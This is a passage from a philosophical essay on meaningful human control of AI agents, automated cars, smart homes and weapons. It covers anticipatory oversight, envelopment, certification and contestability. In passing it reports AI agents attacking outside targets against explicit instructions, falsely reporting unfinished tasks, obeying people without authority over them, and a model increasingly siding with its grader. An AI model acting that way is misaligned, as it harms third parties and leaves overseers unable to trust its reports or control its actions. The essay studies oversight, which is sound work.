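This objection is strongest when people supply every reason at the last moment, but they can supply many reasons much earlier. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) lists several kinds of reasons, and all can be supplied before the car is on the road except tactical ones, such as overtaking, and operational ones, such as steering. Engineers and lawmakers can build traffic rules into a car years before a trip, and the driver can choose the destination before setting off.

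The tracking condition allows people and machines to track together what the machine cannot track alone. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the condition bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour aligns with people's reasons, and less on a direct causal connection between the people and the system at the time. A speed limiter can therefore track a legislator's reasons while the legislator is asleep.

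Baum and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents in their account of anticipatory oversight. People state the rules, values and limits before the agent starts. Afterwards, they inspect what it did and revise their instructions. They can also intervene while it is working, but mainly in circumstances they specified in advance.

Their main example is the research leader whose secretary agent manages her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would save her little work compared with answering the mail herself. If she only checked general statistics occasionally, she could easily miss what mattered to her, such as whether students could still get appointments.

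She could manage a human secretary more easily. A new secretary would pick up the group's customs from colleagues, and she could ask whether he saw why something was important. Baum and colleagues think that neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so she has to write down much of what a human secretary would learn on the job. They call the result a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which in her case might look like this:

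- Purposes: answer routine messages, arrange meetings and keep two mornings a week free for research.
- Limits of authority: the agent may decline invitations from strangers, but may not send unpublished manuscripts to anyone outside the group.
- Considerations: students depend on her supervision, and collaborators trust her to keep their work confidential.
- Escalation conditions: the agent must ask her when it is uncertain, when a message contains a complaint, or when it starts turning away one group of people unusually often.

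The considerations are there because nobody can list every exception to a rule. She might allow the agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but if a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist, that permission no longer applies. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of one action can count against another, depending on the circumstances. Baum and colleagues adopt this view as a working assumption and conclude that the agent must follow reasons and not just a closed list of rules.

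She isn't expected to get everything right at the start. After a week, she might find that the agent had sent the same manuscript to six people, each time for a plausible reason. Each message might have been acceptable alone, but together they circulated confidential work much more widely than she wanted. She would then tighten the limit and check again later. Baum and colleagues call this process of specifying, operating and inspecting a spiral, because each round should leave her with a better agenda.

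### Four ways to fail

The arrangement can break down when people write the agenda, when the system turns it into something the agent can use, when the agent acts, or when people check the results. The table uses the students who could not get appointments to illustrate Baum and colleagues' four kinds of failure, with invented details for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer for it |
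|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes down that students should have priority over journalists. | The leader |
| Translation | She explains why students matter, but the system reduces this to a small bonus in a priority score. | The provider |
| Compliance | The system represents her commitment correctly, but the agent still turns students away to clear her calendar. | The provider |
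| Inspection | The records show the pattern, but she doesn't read them. | The leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

The students would see the same polite refusal in every case, but the remedies differ. A more detailed agenda would correct the specification failure but not the compliance failure. Compliance failures can be serious, as Mythos 5 showed when it sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to.

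Harm can also occur when nobody has done wrong. Suppose a confidential draft reaches a rival by a route no reasonable person would have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader still owes her collaborator an explanation, because her role required her to protect the draft. They call this strict moral answerability. She might justify herself by showing that the agenda was adequate, or admit a gap in it and explain why nobody could fairly have expected her to notice it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

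The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person cannot be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had such an opportunity earlier, when deciding what precautions to take. They add that the person and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

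This is a convincing way to avoid a responsibility gap, and it fits the tracing condition well. But it doesn't show that the system tracked anything. The leader could explain honestly and fully to her collaborator why her agent had ignored the reasons for keeping the draft confidential.

### A case that nobody foresaw

A critic could say that anticipatory oversight only moves the problem. Suppose a student asks the agent for an unpublished manuscript because he suspects that one of its authors invented some of the data. The agenda forbids sharing manuscripts outside the group, but the student is a member. It also includes an instruction to support students, but nothing about misconduct.

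A good human secretary would know that confidentiality is meant to protect researchers from rivals who might steal their ideas, not from questions about their honesty. He would also know that the accusation could be false and could ruin someone's career. He would probably pass the message to the leader straight away, or look for someone else to tell if she was the author under suspicion. To do this, he has to grasp why the stated values matter and apply them to a case the agenda does not mention. This closely resembles the fourth ability on Hills's list, drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason in another case.

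The agent can ask for help if it notices that the message is unusual, and an escalation condition such as "any accusation against a colleague" would catch this one. But the student might write only that he wants to "double-check a few numbers". The agent would then have to recognise a moral issue that nobody had pointed out, as the car had to recognise a hazard early enough to warn its driver. A general instruction to ask when uncertain does not help if the agent is confidently wrong. Mythos 5, for example, had written that its targets were simulated and did not treat the question of whether they were real as a reason to stop.

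Baum and colleagues acknowledge this burden in a footnote. They cite Kilov and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models did well on neatly prepared ethical cases but had trouble picking out the morally relevant features when a situation contained a lot of other material. A busy inbox is full of such material. Newer models may do better, but the arrangement depends on this ability.

Another reply is that inspection will reveal the mistake and the leader can correct the agenda. This is a good answer for errors she can repair. If the agent turns a student away on Monday, she can apologise and see him on Wednesday. But if it sends the student's accusation, with the student's name, to the accused author, she cannot undo the disclosure by revising the agenda later.

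The critic is therefore right that people cannot supply all the understanding in advance, and that the agent must do some of the work of applying a value to a new case. But the critic's conclusion does not follow. The agent needs to behave as someone who understood the value would, even if it has never felt what it is like to lose a career, and people can test whether it does in a range of unfamiliar cases. Anticipatory oversight also leaves the agent fewer difficult cases to resolve alone, because the agent knows its user's commitments and has clear instructions about when to ask.

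How much easier this is depends on how well the agent tracks the agenda. Baum and colleagues say the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes. That is a useful test, but an agent could pass it by following the wording closely. If the leader replaced "students depend on my supervision" with "my students rely on me for guidance", the agent's behaviour should not change in any important way. If she added that one student was close to giving up, the agent should find him a time quickly, even though the rest of the agenda was the same. Testers would need both kinds of edit, as with the wolves and huskies.

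### Real control and the appearance of it

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that their proposal could create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce an impressive agenda and keep regular inspection records without changing what the agent does. They admit that their requirements don't prevent this, but reply that they make the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda gives reasons, not just a checklist, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The person in charge also remains answerable whether or not they filled in the forms.

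The reply is fair, but detecting the illusion takes attention, which was already scarce. Suppose the secretary agent handles 40 items an hour for a 40-hour week, or 1,600 items. If the leader spent one minute checking each, she would need almost 27 hours. If she read a random 5% instead, she would see 80 items. If only 20 of the 1,600 were requests from students, she would expect to see one of them, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A count of refusals by type of sender would reveal it in seconds, but she would have to think to ask for one or use software that looked for such patterns automatically.

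Baum and colleagues agree that explanations don't count as oversight if there are too many for anyone to read. They require records that a person can realistically inspect, and they say that the leader's organisation must give her time to inspect them. They also want changes to the agenda to take effect quickly, without retraining the whole system. This arrangement has an advantage over last-second supervision, because the leader can set aside an afternoon to think about her students, while a driver has only a few seconds to understand a road.

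Another objection is that her success depends on luck. Two equally careful leaders could write similar agendas, with only one including the consideration that later matters. Baum and colleagues accept this. In their view, luck can affect whether a leader has a good justification or excuse, but both leaders must answer for what their agents do. This seems right for responsibility, but it does little to help the people whom the unlucky leader's agent harms. They also need the standing and resources to challenge what it did, which the proposal assumes but cannot provide.

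The account also covers only cases in which one person oversees one or more agents in a recognisable role. It does not yet cover several people sharing an agent, or agents negotiating with each other. For example, if the secretary agent arranged meetings with another person's secretary agent, a student might lose an appointment because of how the two agents interacted, without either user's agenda explaining the loss.

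Baum and colleagues also do not claim that current systems meet their requirements. They cite a study in which researchers tried to make working AI agents misbehave and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. Such false reports are especially damaging because inspection relies on accurate records. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents cannot meet the requirements, people should postpone using them rather than lower the standard. Few people would call a secretary agent high-risk, so the leader might reasonably let one arrange her travel in the meantime and go on answering her students herself.

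## Limiting where and what an AI system may decide

A research leader might let an AI agent book her travel but answer her students herself. The agent does not need to understand what she owes her students, because it never decides anything about them. Some writers want to limit AI systems in general this way. People would work out in advance which situations call for moral judgment, then keep the system out of them by controlling where it operates or what it can do. If this worked, it would matter much less whether critics are right that machines cannot respond to moral reasons.

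### Separate lanes

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested separate lanes for automated cars, which are a limit of this kind. They present the lanes as a consequence of the tracking condition, because designers can either make a machine more responsive to moral reasons or arrange its surroundings so that fewer morally difficult situations arise.

Limiting the environment is a way to meet the tracking condition, even though a car in its own lane is no better at noticing cyclists than it was before. Nozick's theory of knowledge helps to explain why. Removing the fake barns around Henry would let him know that he was looking at a real one, without improving his eyesight. Similarly, tracking depends on how a system would behave in situations that could easily arise. If a solid barrier keeps cyclists out of the lane, a cyclist in front of the car is no longer such a situation.

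A painted line would not be an adequate barrier, because a cyclist could easily swerve across it. Moral reasons can also arise inside the lane, for instance if a passenger has a heart attack, and either the car or a person must still respond to them.

### From a value to a requirement

Before designers can set limits, they need to know what the limits should protect. Value-sensitive design offers a procedure for this, which *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) applies to household devices. One of its examples is a doorbell camera made by Ring, an Amazon subsidiary. John Baker Orange of Alabama bought one in July 2019. Weeks later, a stranger spoke through it, commenting on his children as they played basketball in front of the house. Orange sued, complaining that Ring had not required a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the customer's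 phone.

Umbrello describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more:

- In conceptual investigations, they study existing literature to identify the values at stake and the people a device affects, including people who never use it.
- In empirical investigations, they use interviews and surveys to find out whether those people see the values in the same way.
- In technical investigations, they examine how the technology supports or restricts the values. For example, an assistant that is good at restocking the fridge needs data that its owner may want to keep private.

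Engineers cannot build "security" directly, so Umbrello uses a method from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, that translates values into norms and norms into requirements. A norm is a guide to acting on a value, and may be a general aim or a law. A requirement is specific enough to check whether a product meets it. The table breaks three of Umbrello's examples into values, norms and requirements.

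| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the camera against intruders. | The camera asks for a second proof of identity at login. |
| Energy efficiency | Follow the European standard for devices on standby. | The device uses no more than 0.5 watts on standby. |
| Neighbours' rest | Follow the Italian rule on silence in towns from 11 pm to 7 am. | The speaker stays below a set volume during those hours. |

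In one scenario, Mary tells her home assistant late at night to turn the music up to maximum, but it stops at 40%. Legislators and designers have already weighed her enjoyment against her neighbours' rest, so the assistant needs only a clock and a volume limit, not an understanding of why neighbours want to sleep.

The clock is a good substitute for moral understanding as long as people sleep at the usual times, but it would not protect a nurse next door who works at night and sleeps during the day. Like the classifier that looked for snow, the assistant responds to something that usually accompanies the relevant fact. If the limit also applied to a fire alarm, it could endanger the people it was meant to protect, unless the designer had thought to add an exception for alarms.

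Umbrello keeps the tracking condition and proposes value-sensitive design as a way to meet it. Mary's assistant can meet the condition even while disobeying her, because it responds to the more distal reasons of the state and the designers. But Umbrello counts objectives, programs and strategies as reasons, which makes the condition easier to meet than if only normative reasons counted. Umbrello acknowledges that the argument shows only that the approach is conceptually feasible, and that it needs real case studies.

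Umbrello (2021) adapts the account to weapons in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*. The thesis keeps tracking and tracing at the level of design and adds an operational level, which covers how armed forces plan and carry out missions. Umbrello argues that with control at both levels, even a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision becomes unproblematic. The thesis also modifies value-sensitive design for AI. In this version, designers draw norms from a set of principles for socially beneficial AI and distinguish values that a system should promote from those it must merely respect. They continue the design process after release, since a system that learns may drift from the values they built into it.

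### Envelopment

Robbins doubts that anyone should try to make machines respond to moral reasons, and emphasizes what people know about a machine. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) borrows the idea of "envelopment" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. Floridi uses "envelopment" to mean building an environment around a simple machine so that it can do its job despite its limits. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box designed for washing dishes. A humanoid robot at a kitchen sink would have to cope with whatever it found there. Robbins imagines it scrubbing a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate.

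Floridi wanted to explain when robots succeed. Robbins turns the idea into a test of whether people should use a machine at all. To confine a machine so that its limits do no harm, they need to know five things about it. A program that examines photographs of moles for skin cancer illustrates them:

- **Training data:** photographs of moles, mostly on fair skin, so the program does poorly on darker skin.
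- **Inputs:** a photograph of a mole.
- **Function:** to detect skin cancer.
- **Outputs:** "malignant" or "not malignant".
- **Boundaries:** the situations in which people intend to use it, such as examining moles in a clinic.

A doctor who knows these things can decide which patients to use the program for without knowing how it reaches its answers. Robbins considers this an important advantage over demanding explanations, because such programs may work well by using patterns that people cannot put into words.

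People do not always have to restrict the inputs. Robbins points out that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could receive live video from security cameras all over the world and still be harmless, because it can only make legal moves in the game. A machine with swinging hammers may also be acceptable if it stays inside a protected arena. The difficult cases are systems that can encounter almost anything and can also do serious harm. The table applies this reasoning to some of Robbins's examples.

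| System | What it may encounter | What it can do | Enveloped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A position on a Go board | Make a legal move | Yes |
| Detector of cardiac arrest | Sound from emergency calls | Alert the operator | Yes |
| Robot that decides which hospital patients go first | Any patient with any complaint | Make a dying patient wait | No |
| Self-driving car on ordinary roads | Almost anything | Hit someone | No |

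Robbins argues that the cardiac arrest detector is acceptable partly because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without it. This is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as they did before. If they come to rely on the alert, someone could die whom an operator would once have saved. The envelope therefore has to include the operators who use the detector.

Robbins holds that only enveloped machines are under meaningful human control. Envelopment resembles the defined moral domain that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require, but Robbins does not also require the machine to track anyone's reasons. He accepts that even a perfectly enveloped machine can be unacceptable, because people could use it to design a deadly virus or it could be bad at its job.

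### Outputs that amount to value judgements

Robbins has also proposed that people should not let machines produce outputs that amount to value judgements. Suppose a bank writes down its criteria for granting loans and a simple program applies them without tiring. Anyone at the bank can examine and criticise the criteria. If the bank instead trains a program on past loans, the program develops criteria that nobody can read. In Robbins's view, the bank has then lost control over what should count in favour of an applicant. He accepts that machines may apply people's standards better than people do, but he does not want machines to set those standards.

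This rule would keep machines from making many decisions that seem to require moral understanding. It also favours outputs that people can check, such as whether a mole is malignant.

In practice, it is harder to separate facts from values. Suppose the program that examines moles gives a probability of cancer, and someone must choose how high that probability has to be before the program reports "malignant". Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer, one setting finds 19 of the cancers and gives 200 healthy people a false alarm. A stricter setting finds only 15 of the cancers but gives only 30 false alarms. Whoever chooses between them has to weigh four more missed cancers against 170 more false alarms, which is a value judgement even though the program's output looks purely factual.

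Robbins's rule can accommodate this case if doctors choose the setting themselves. We can then read the rule as requiring people to find the value judgements hidden in a system and make those judgements before using it. This is feasible for a program with one threshold, but much less so for a car that must choose between braking hard for a dog and protecting the motorcyclist close behind. Braking settles a conflict between values here, even though "brake" is not an evaluative word, and there is no time to consult a person.

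### Limits set before launch

Commanders can also make moral decisions in advance. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends using some weapons that are "off the loop", meaning that nobody can guide or stop them after launch. Wood argues that people can control such weapons by setting limits before launch.

The main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The people deploying it can compensate for this in several ways:

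1. They limit the hardware, for instance by choosing a weapon with a short range and a small explosive charge.
2. They limit the place and time. They could avoid farmland and building sites, or attack at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may still be in the field.
3. They specify the target. They could require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, and give it a list of markings that it must never attack.

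The weapon doesn't need to recognise that a farmer is a civilian if the commander has made sure that no farmer is likely to be there. Like Roorda, who relied on NATO's targeting procedures, Wood places control in the decisions before launch.

Unlike Umbrello, Wood rejects the tracking condition. Wood's counterexample is a smart thermostat that detects how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature accordingly. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood says that it is still under the owner's control and that the owner has simply failed to consider the colleague.

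This is a good objection if the thermostat must respond to normative reasons, such as the colleague's health. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said that a weapon can meet the tracking condition by serving its commander's wrongful aims. By the same reasoning, the thermostat meets the condition by serving its owner's wish for comfort, so it is not a counterexample. Those who prefer the stricter reading can accept that the thermostat fails the condition but still hold the owner responsible, because the owner understands what it does.

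Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload their will. A commander who carefully plans an attack by an unsupervised weapon may exercise more control than an officer who approves targets recommended by software, because the officer makes each final choice but may simply defer to the software. This is a convincing reason not to treat approval as control.

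The argument assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Even then, limits can fail. If the weapon destroys a bulldozer at night, Wood still counts it as under control as long as the commander knew of this risk and took precautions, much as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building that might contain civilians. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible. But the bulldozer's driver may have been out at night to dig survivors from the rubble of an earlier attack. War disrupts the habits the commander relied on to keep civilians out of the way, and the weapon could not respond to the driver's presence.

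### Certifying weapons

Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants to replace the demand for human control over each use of a weapon with what she calls meaningful human certification. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. The weapon's makers and military buyers must show by rigorous testing that it can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

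Cummings describes a 1994 case in which human control at the last moment did not prevent a disaster. American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Pilots under time pressure often fail to consider all the relevant information, so requiring a person to make the final decision may add little moral judgment.

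She argues that some weapons already meet her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away, to within about a metre, and it does not get tired or frightened. In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine learning met the standard against moving or unexpected targets. Image-recognition programs then could fail to identify a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles in unusual positions are common on a battlefield. Her proposal does not depend on that judgment, because a later weapon could pass the tests.

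But a certified weapon can still hit the wrong target. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, when the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The satellite-guided strike hit the coordinates it was given, so better aim would not have prevented the deaths. The CIA had got the coordinates wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

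A correctly chosen target can also become wrong to strike while the missile is in flight. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 550 miles an hour, so it takes nearly two hours to travel 1,000 miles. In that time, families may take shelter in the warehouse it was sent to destroy. The missile will not respond to their presence unless someone is watching and can redirect it.

Certification also divides knowledge between the people who test a weapon and those who choose its targets. If commanders treat the certificate as a guarantee, no one may have both the technical and the moral understanding that the tracing condition requires. A useful certificate would therefore have to state the weapon's limits in terms that commanders understand.

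### Places that people cannot close off

A country would have to rebuild its roads to envelop self-driving cars fully. Robbins describes Floridi's idea as one in which road signs and lane markings send signals directly to the cars, which cannot leave these roads, while human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists have to stay off them. Robbins concludes that if this is too expensive, it is wrong to put such cars on ordinary roads. He considers the objection that people would die as a result if the cars could prevent accidents, but answers mainly that envelopment leaves plenty of other uses for AI. That answer does not address the preventable deaths, so the objection remains strong wherever there is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

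Some roads are easier to adapt for automated cars than others. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that motorway traffic is relatively predictable, whereas pedestrians in cities often cross away from marked crossings. Some might deliberately step in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. Cities could try to make pedestrians more predictable, for example by giving them devices that buzz to warn of danger. But this could restrict people's freedom and privacy, and it would be unfair to pedestrians who never chose to share the streets with automated cars. An expert group advising the European Commission held that the cars should adapt to vulnerable road users, rather than the reverse.

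Floridi also worries that people may adapt their lives to what machines require. If governments spent heavily on special roads for driverless cars, people who could not afford such cars might have to use neglected roads. Designers therefore have to consider how an envelope affects people outside it, as well as whether it works.

On a battlefield, the enemy has a reason to exploit the limits. If an army never sends its anti-tank weapon into farmland, the enemy can hide tanks there. If the army then allows the weapon to attack in farmland at night, farmers are safe only if they stay home at night. Limits still reduce the number of situations a weapon may encounter, and they work best at sea or in remote areas with few civilians. They work less well in a contested city, because an army cannot control conditions there as a manufacturer controls the inside of a dishwasher.

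### Agents without fixed inputs

Another reason general-purpose AI agents are difficult to envelop is that their tasks and inputs are so varied. The research leader's secretary agent, for instance, may receive a message about almost anything. Robbins accepted in 2019 that his approach would exclude general AI, which has many tasks and unlimited inputs, but thought this hardly mattered because he did not expect such AI soon. Agents built on general-purpose models now write software and manage correspondence, so the exclusion matters a great deal.

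People can still limit what an AI agent does. Its provider could block it from sending attachments or spending money, and a company could run a programming agent on a computer with no internet connection. Such limits are valuable because they do not depend on the agent's judgment or obedience. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have reached the software project it tried to attack, whatever it believed about the project's maintainer.

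But the most useful outputs are often the hardest to limit. An agent that can write freely to other people can make a promise, reveal a secret or insult someone, even if it can't send attachments. The leader could restrict it to a few standard replies, but then it would do little more than a booking form.

Envelopment therefore suits systems with a narrow task and results that people can check, as long as their surroundings are closed or their outputs can do little harm. The program that examines moles fits this description when doctors know its weaknesses. Envelopment does not suit systems that are useful because they can handle situations nobody has listed, and it does not help when an unexpected moral reason arises inside the limits. Robbins's rule about value judgements would restrict the secretary agent further. The agent could not decide for itself which messages were most important,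 because putting a student's request ahead of a journalist's is a value judgement. The leader would have to sort the messages herself or give the agent an order of priority to apply.

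## Keeping AI systems open to correction after deployment

Even with a priority list from the research leader, her agent would sooner or later receive a message that the list ranked wrongly. Any limit that people set in advance has this weakness, because they set it before they have seen everything the system will meet. Several researchers at Delft therefore accept that an AI system will sometimes miss a moral reason, and they want people to be able to notice when this happens and change the system.

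### How a system can lose its values

Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that designers cannot settle an AI system's values permanently, because the system may keep changing in use. It contains artificial agents that take in signals from their surroundings and can change how they operate without human involvement. A system "disembodies" a value its designers built in when it adapts so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances.

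Suppose a newspaper designs a program to recommend articles from across the political spectrum. The program learns from clicks, and readers click more on articles they agree with. A year later, most readers see only one side. Nobody at the newspaper chose this, and someone who inspected only the original design would not discover it.

A mismatch can also arise while the system stays the same. Delft Design for Values (2019) describes a project led by van de Poel on systems, such as energy networks, that stay in use so long that they no longer fit society's values.

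Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may be careless, as the newspaper's designers would have been if they had never checked what readers saw. They may take every reasonable precaution and still be ignorant of something nobody could have known at the time. Or the outcome may be indeterminate because it depends on events and choices that have not happened yet, such as what readers will click next year. Value-sensitive design mainly helps designers take more care. Van de Poel considers it necessary, but it cannot remove ignorance or indeterminacy, which he thinks affect AI more than older technology.

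He argues from general features of AI and does not document a deployed system that lost a value. Many current language models also stay fixed after release until their makers replace them, though a value can also be lost in the replacement. In the simulated hacking tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders much more often than its predecessors.

### The case against moral machines

Machine ethicists propose that if a system will change in ways nobody can predict, its makers could give it moral reasoning so that it keeps its own changes within moral limits. Van de Poel objects that we are "still very far removed from anything like artificial moral intelligence", partly because nobody fully understands what human moral abilities consist of. He adds that if responsible AI depended on such machines, this would be a good reason for a moratorium on AI.

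His judgement of the technology, which he published in 2023 and supported with works from 2019 and 2020, needs updating. The tests described earlier suggest that language models now have some of the abilities involved in moral reasoning, though they use them unreliably. Gaps in the theory of human morality also prove little about what engineers can build, since they have trained models to write fluent prose without a complete theory of how people do it.

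Van de Poel's other objection would apply even to a morally competent machine, because it would still be ignorant of some facts and its effects would depend on things that had not happened yet. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he also warns that the added complexity may backfire. More complex systems tend to be more tightly coupled, so an unexpected event in one part easily disrupts the others.

This is a good reason to expect that even moral machines would need correction, but a weaker reason to think that they would make matters worse. The warning about complexity applies better to a separate moral module added to an existing machine than to a model that learns about morality alongside everything else in training. Van de Poel's own proposal also adds parts that can fail, such as monitoring software. A system that noticed some of the reasons its designers had missed would presumably need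 less correction.

### Values that govern change

Van de Poel wants people to have meaningful human control over how an AI system changes. He proposes "meta-values", which govern how a system may change over time, whereas ordinary values such as privacy concern what it does at a given moment. The table applies his main candidate meta-values to the newspaper's program, with invented examples.

| Meta-value | What it requires | At the newspaper |
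|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can return the system to an earlier state. | Editors restore last year's version. |
| Adaptability | People can change the system when they need to. | Editors make it recommend more local news. |
| Transparency | People can find out how and why it changed. | Records show that clicks on angry headlines drove the change. |
| Accountability | Someone must answer for how it changed. | A named editor explains why nobody acted sooner. |

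Van de Poel suggests that a system could be made reversible by storing versions of itself from time to time, so that people can go back to an earlier one, as they can after a software update. They also need to understand how the system changed, both to choose a version and to keep the same change from happening again. Understanding how a system changed is separate from explaining a single decision. A court that used an AI system would need to know both why the system reached a particular decision and how its way of deciding had changed over the years.

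The study of OpenAI's o3 described earlier depended on stored versions of the model. By comparing versions from different stages of training, the researchers showed that the model increasingly sided with its grader.

Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off his list of meta-values. He wants the meta-values to be immutable, and what counts as fair or harmful depends much more on context, and is more likely to change, than what counts as reversible. Suppose a bank in 1960 had built its idea of fairness into a program that nobody could alter. The program might still reject loan applications from married women without their husbands' signatures. Van de Poel prefers to deal with such values in ordinary design, where people can revise them.

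This is sensible, but it makes the meta-values compatible with bad systems. They preserve the ability to correct a system, but the people who hold that ability may use it badly. For example, a secret police force could keep excellent records of how its surveillance program had changed and restore an earlier version whenever a new one identified too few dissidents.

### Leaving room for people to intervene

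Engineers often make a product safer by limiting how people can use it. Some chain saws, for example, run only while the user presses both a lock-out switch and the rear handle, which makes it much harder to saw off a hand by accident. Van de Poel approves of the switch but thinks designers of AI systems should often leave people more room to intervene. He distinguishes technical indeterminacy, such as the unpredictable development of a learning algorithm, from human indeterminacy, the degree to which a system is open to deliberate human intervention.

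He wants some human indeterminacy for several reasons. It lets people respond to unforeseen consequences. It also lets users, including future ones, follow priorities that differ from the designers', which he considers more democratic. And when a system develops unexpectedly, people can keep it under control only if they can intervene.

People can misuse this freedom. Van de Poel replies that designers should decide case by case how much to allow, and that some misuse may be worth accepting. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a Delft dissertation on the control of AI, Kuilman (2025) describes a case that shows who may be harmed. In 2018 a court found a man guilty of eavesdropping on his estranged wife through the microphone of a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the heating and lights. The tablet was open to a use its designers had not intended, but this helped only the man. Human indeterminacy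 therefore protects people only if those whom a system can harm are among those who can intervene.

An AI system can be open to correction even under strict limits on what it may do. A hospital could prevent a program from ever discharging a patient and still let doctors overrule its advice and have it retrained.

### The bomb on the wagon

Van de Poel is mainly concerned with systems that change. In *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) argue that designers cannot list all the relevant moral reasons beforehand, so even a system that never changed would need correction. They quote Alan Turing, who considered a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one. If a fault made both lights come on, stopping might seem safest, but it could cause some further difficulty later. Turing thought it impossible to write rules for every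 eventuality.

Kuilman and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in the early decades of AI research. Programs at that time often represented the world as a list of logical statements. Suppose such a program has recorded that a box is red and in the kitchen, and then moves it to the hall. The program must update the location but not the colour. Checking every statement after every action wastes a lot of time, but if the program checks only some of them, it may miss one that is no longer true.

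Philosophers broadened this into a problem about relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a particular context.

The best-known illustration comes from Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, plans to pull out the wagon holding the battery, and does so before the bomb goes off. R1 knew that the bomb was on the same wagon, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

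The designers then build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, as it starts to work out how often the wheels would turn. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) also retells the story of a third robot, which is designed to ignore irrelevant implications but is still identifying them when its bomb explodes.

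Conscious Entities notes that the original problem arose for programs that could draw conclusions only by formal logic, an approach few people still expect to succeed. A current language model would probably see the danger in R1's plan at once. But Kuilman and colleagues argue that the problem remains for designers, who must choose a learning system's data and goal even though they cannot test it in every situation. They mention a navigation system that sent drivers through Californian wildfires. A program that looks for quiet roads could easily do this, because the roads towards a fire have little traffic.

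Nobody needs more moral understanding to see what was wrong in these cases. R1's designers knew explosions are bad, and everyone knows it is wrong to send drivers into a fire. The designers failed to foresee that a particular fact would matter. Designers with perfect moral understanding could make the same mistake, because their knowledge and time would still be limited. The critics of the tracking condition are wrong if they think a lack of moral understanding is the only obstacle to meeting it. But the frame problem does not make such understanding unnecessary, because someone still has to recognise an overlooked fact as a moral reason once it is discovered.

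If the tracking condition requires only satisfactory responsiveness, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, then Kuilman's dissertation is too pessimistic in calling tracking "highly intractable". A system could respond well to the reasons that are likely to arise in its work even if nobody could list every reason that might. The frame problem still makes it impossible to guarantee that no important reason has been left out.

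### Objections as a source of reasons

Kuilman and colleagues want to find the missing reasons through contestability, a built-in way for people to challenge a system's decisions and have the system changed. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) similarly describes it as a property that keeps AI systems open to human intervention throughout their lifecycles. Researchers have often treated contestability as a protection for individuals, who should be able to challenge an automated decision before it takes effect. Kuilman and colleagues add that an objection can show designers what they overlooked.

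People can object to an AI system at every stage of its design and use. While designers are choosing the system's goals, they can invite the people it will affect to dispute the plans, though they may forget some of those people. Recommendation programs, for instance, mostly target adults, but children use them too. Designers may need to consider a child's education and development as well as what the child wants to watch. After release, users can object to particular results. Software can also warn when users' interests have drifted from what the model learned.

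TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives* describes research that applies contestability to camera cars, which can detect rubbish, broken street lights and other things city administrators want to know about. Suppose such a car reports a pile of furniture on the pavement as illegal dumping. The owner objects that her landlord has just evicted her and she has nowhere to put it. The camera detected the furniture correctly, but nobody had considered evictions when deciding what the car should report.

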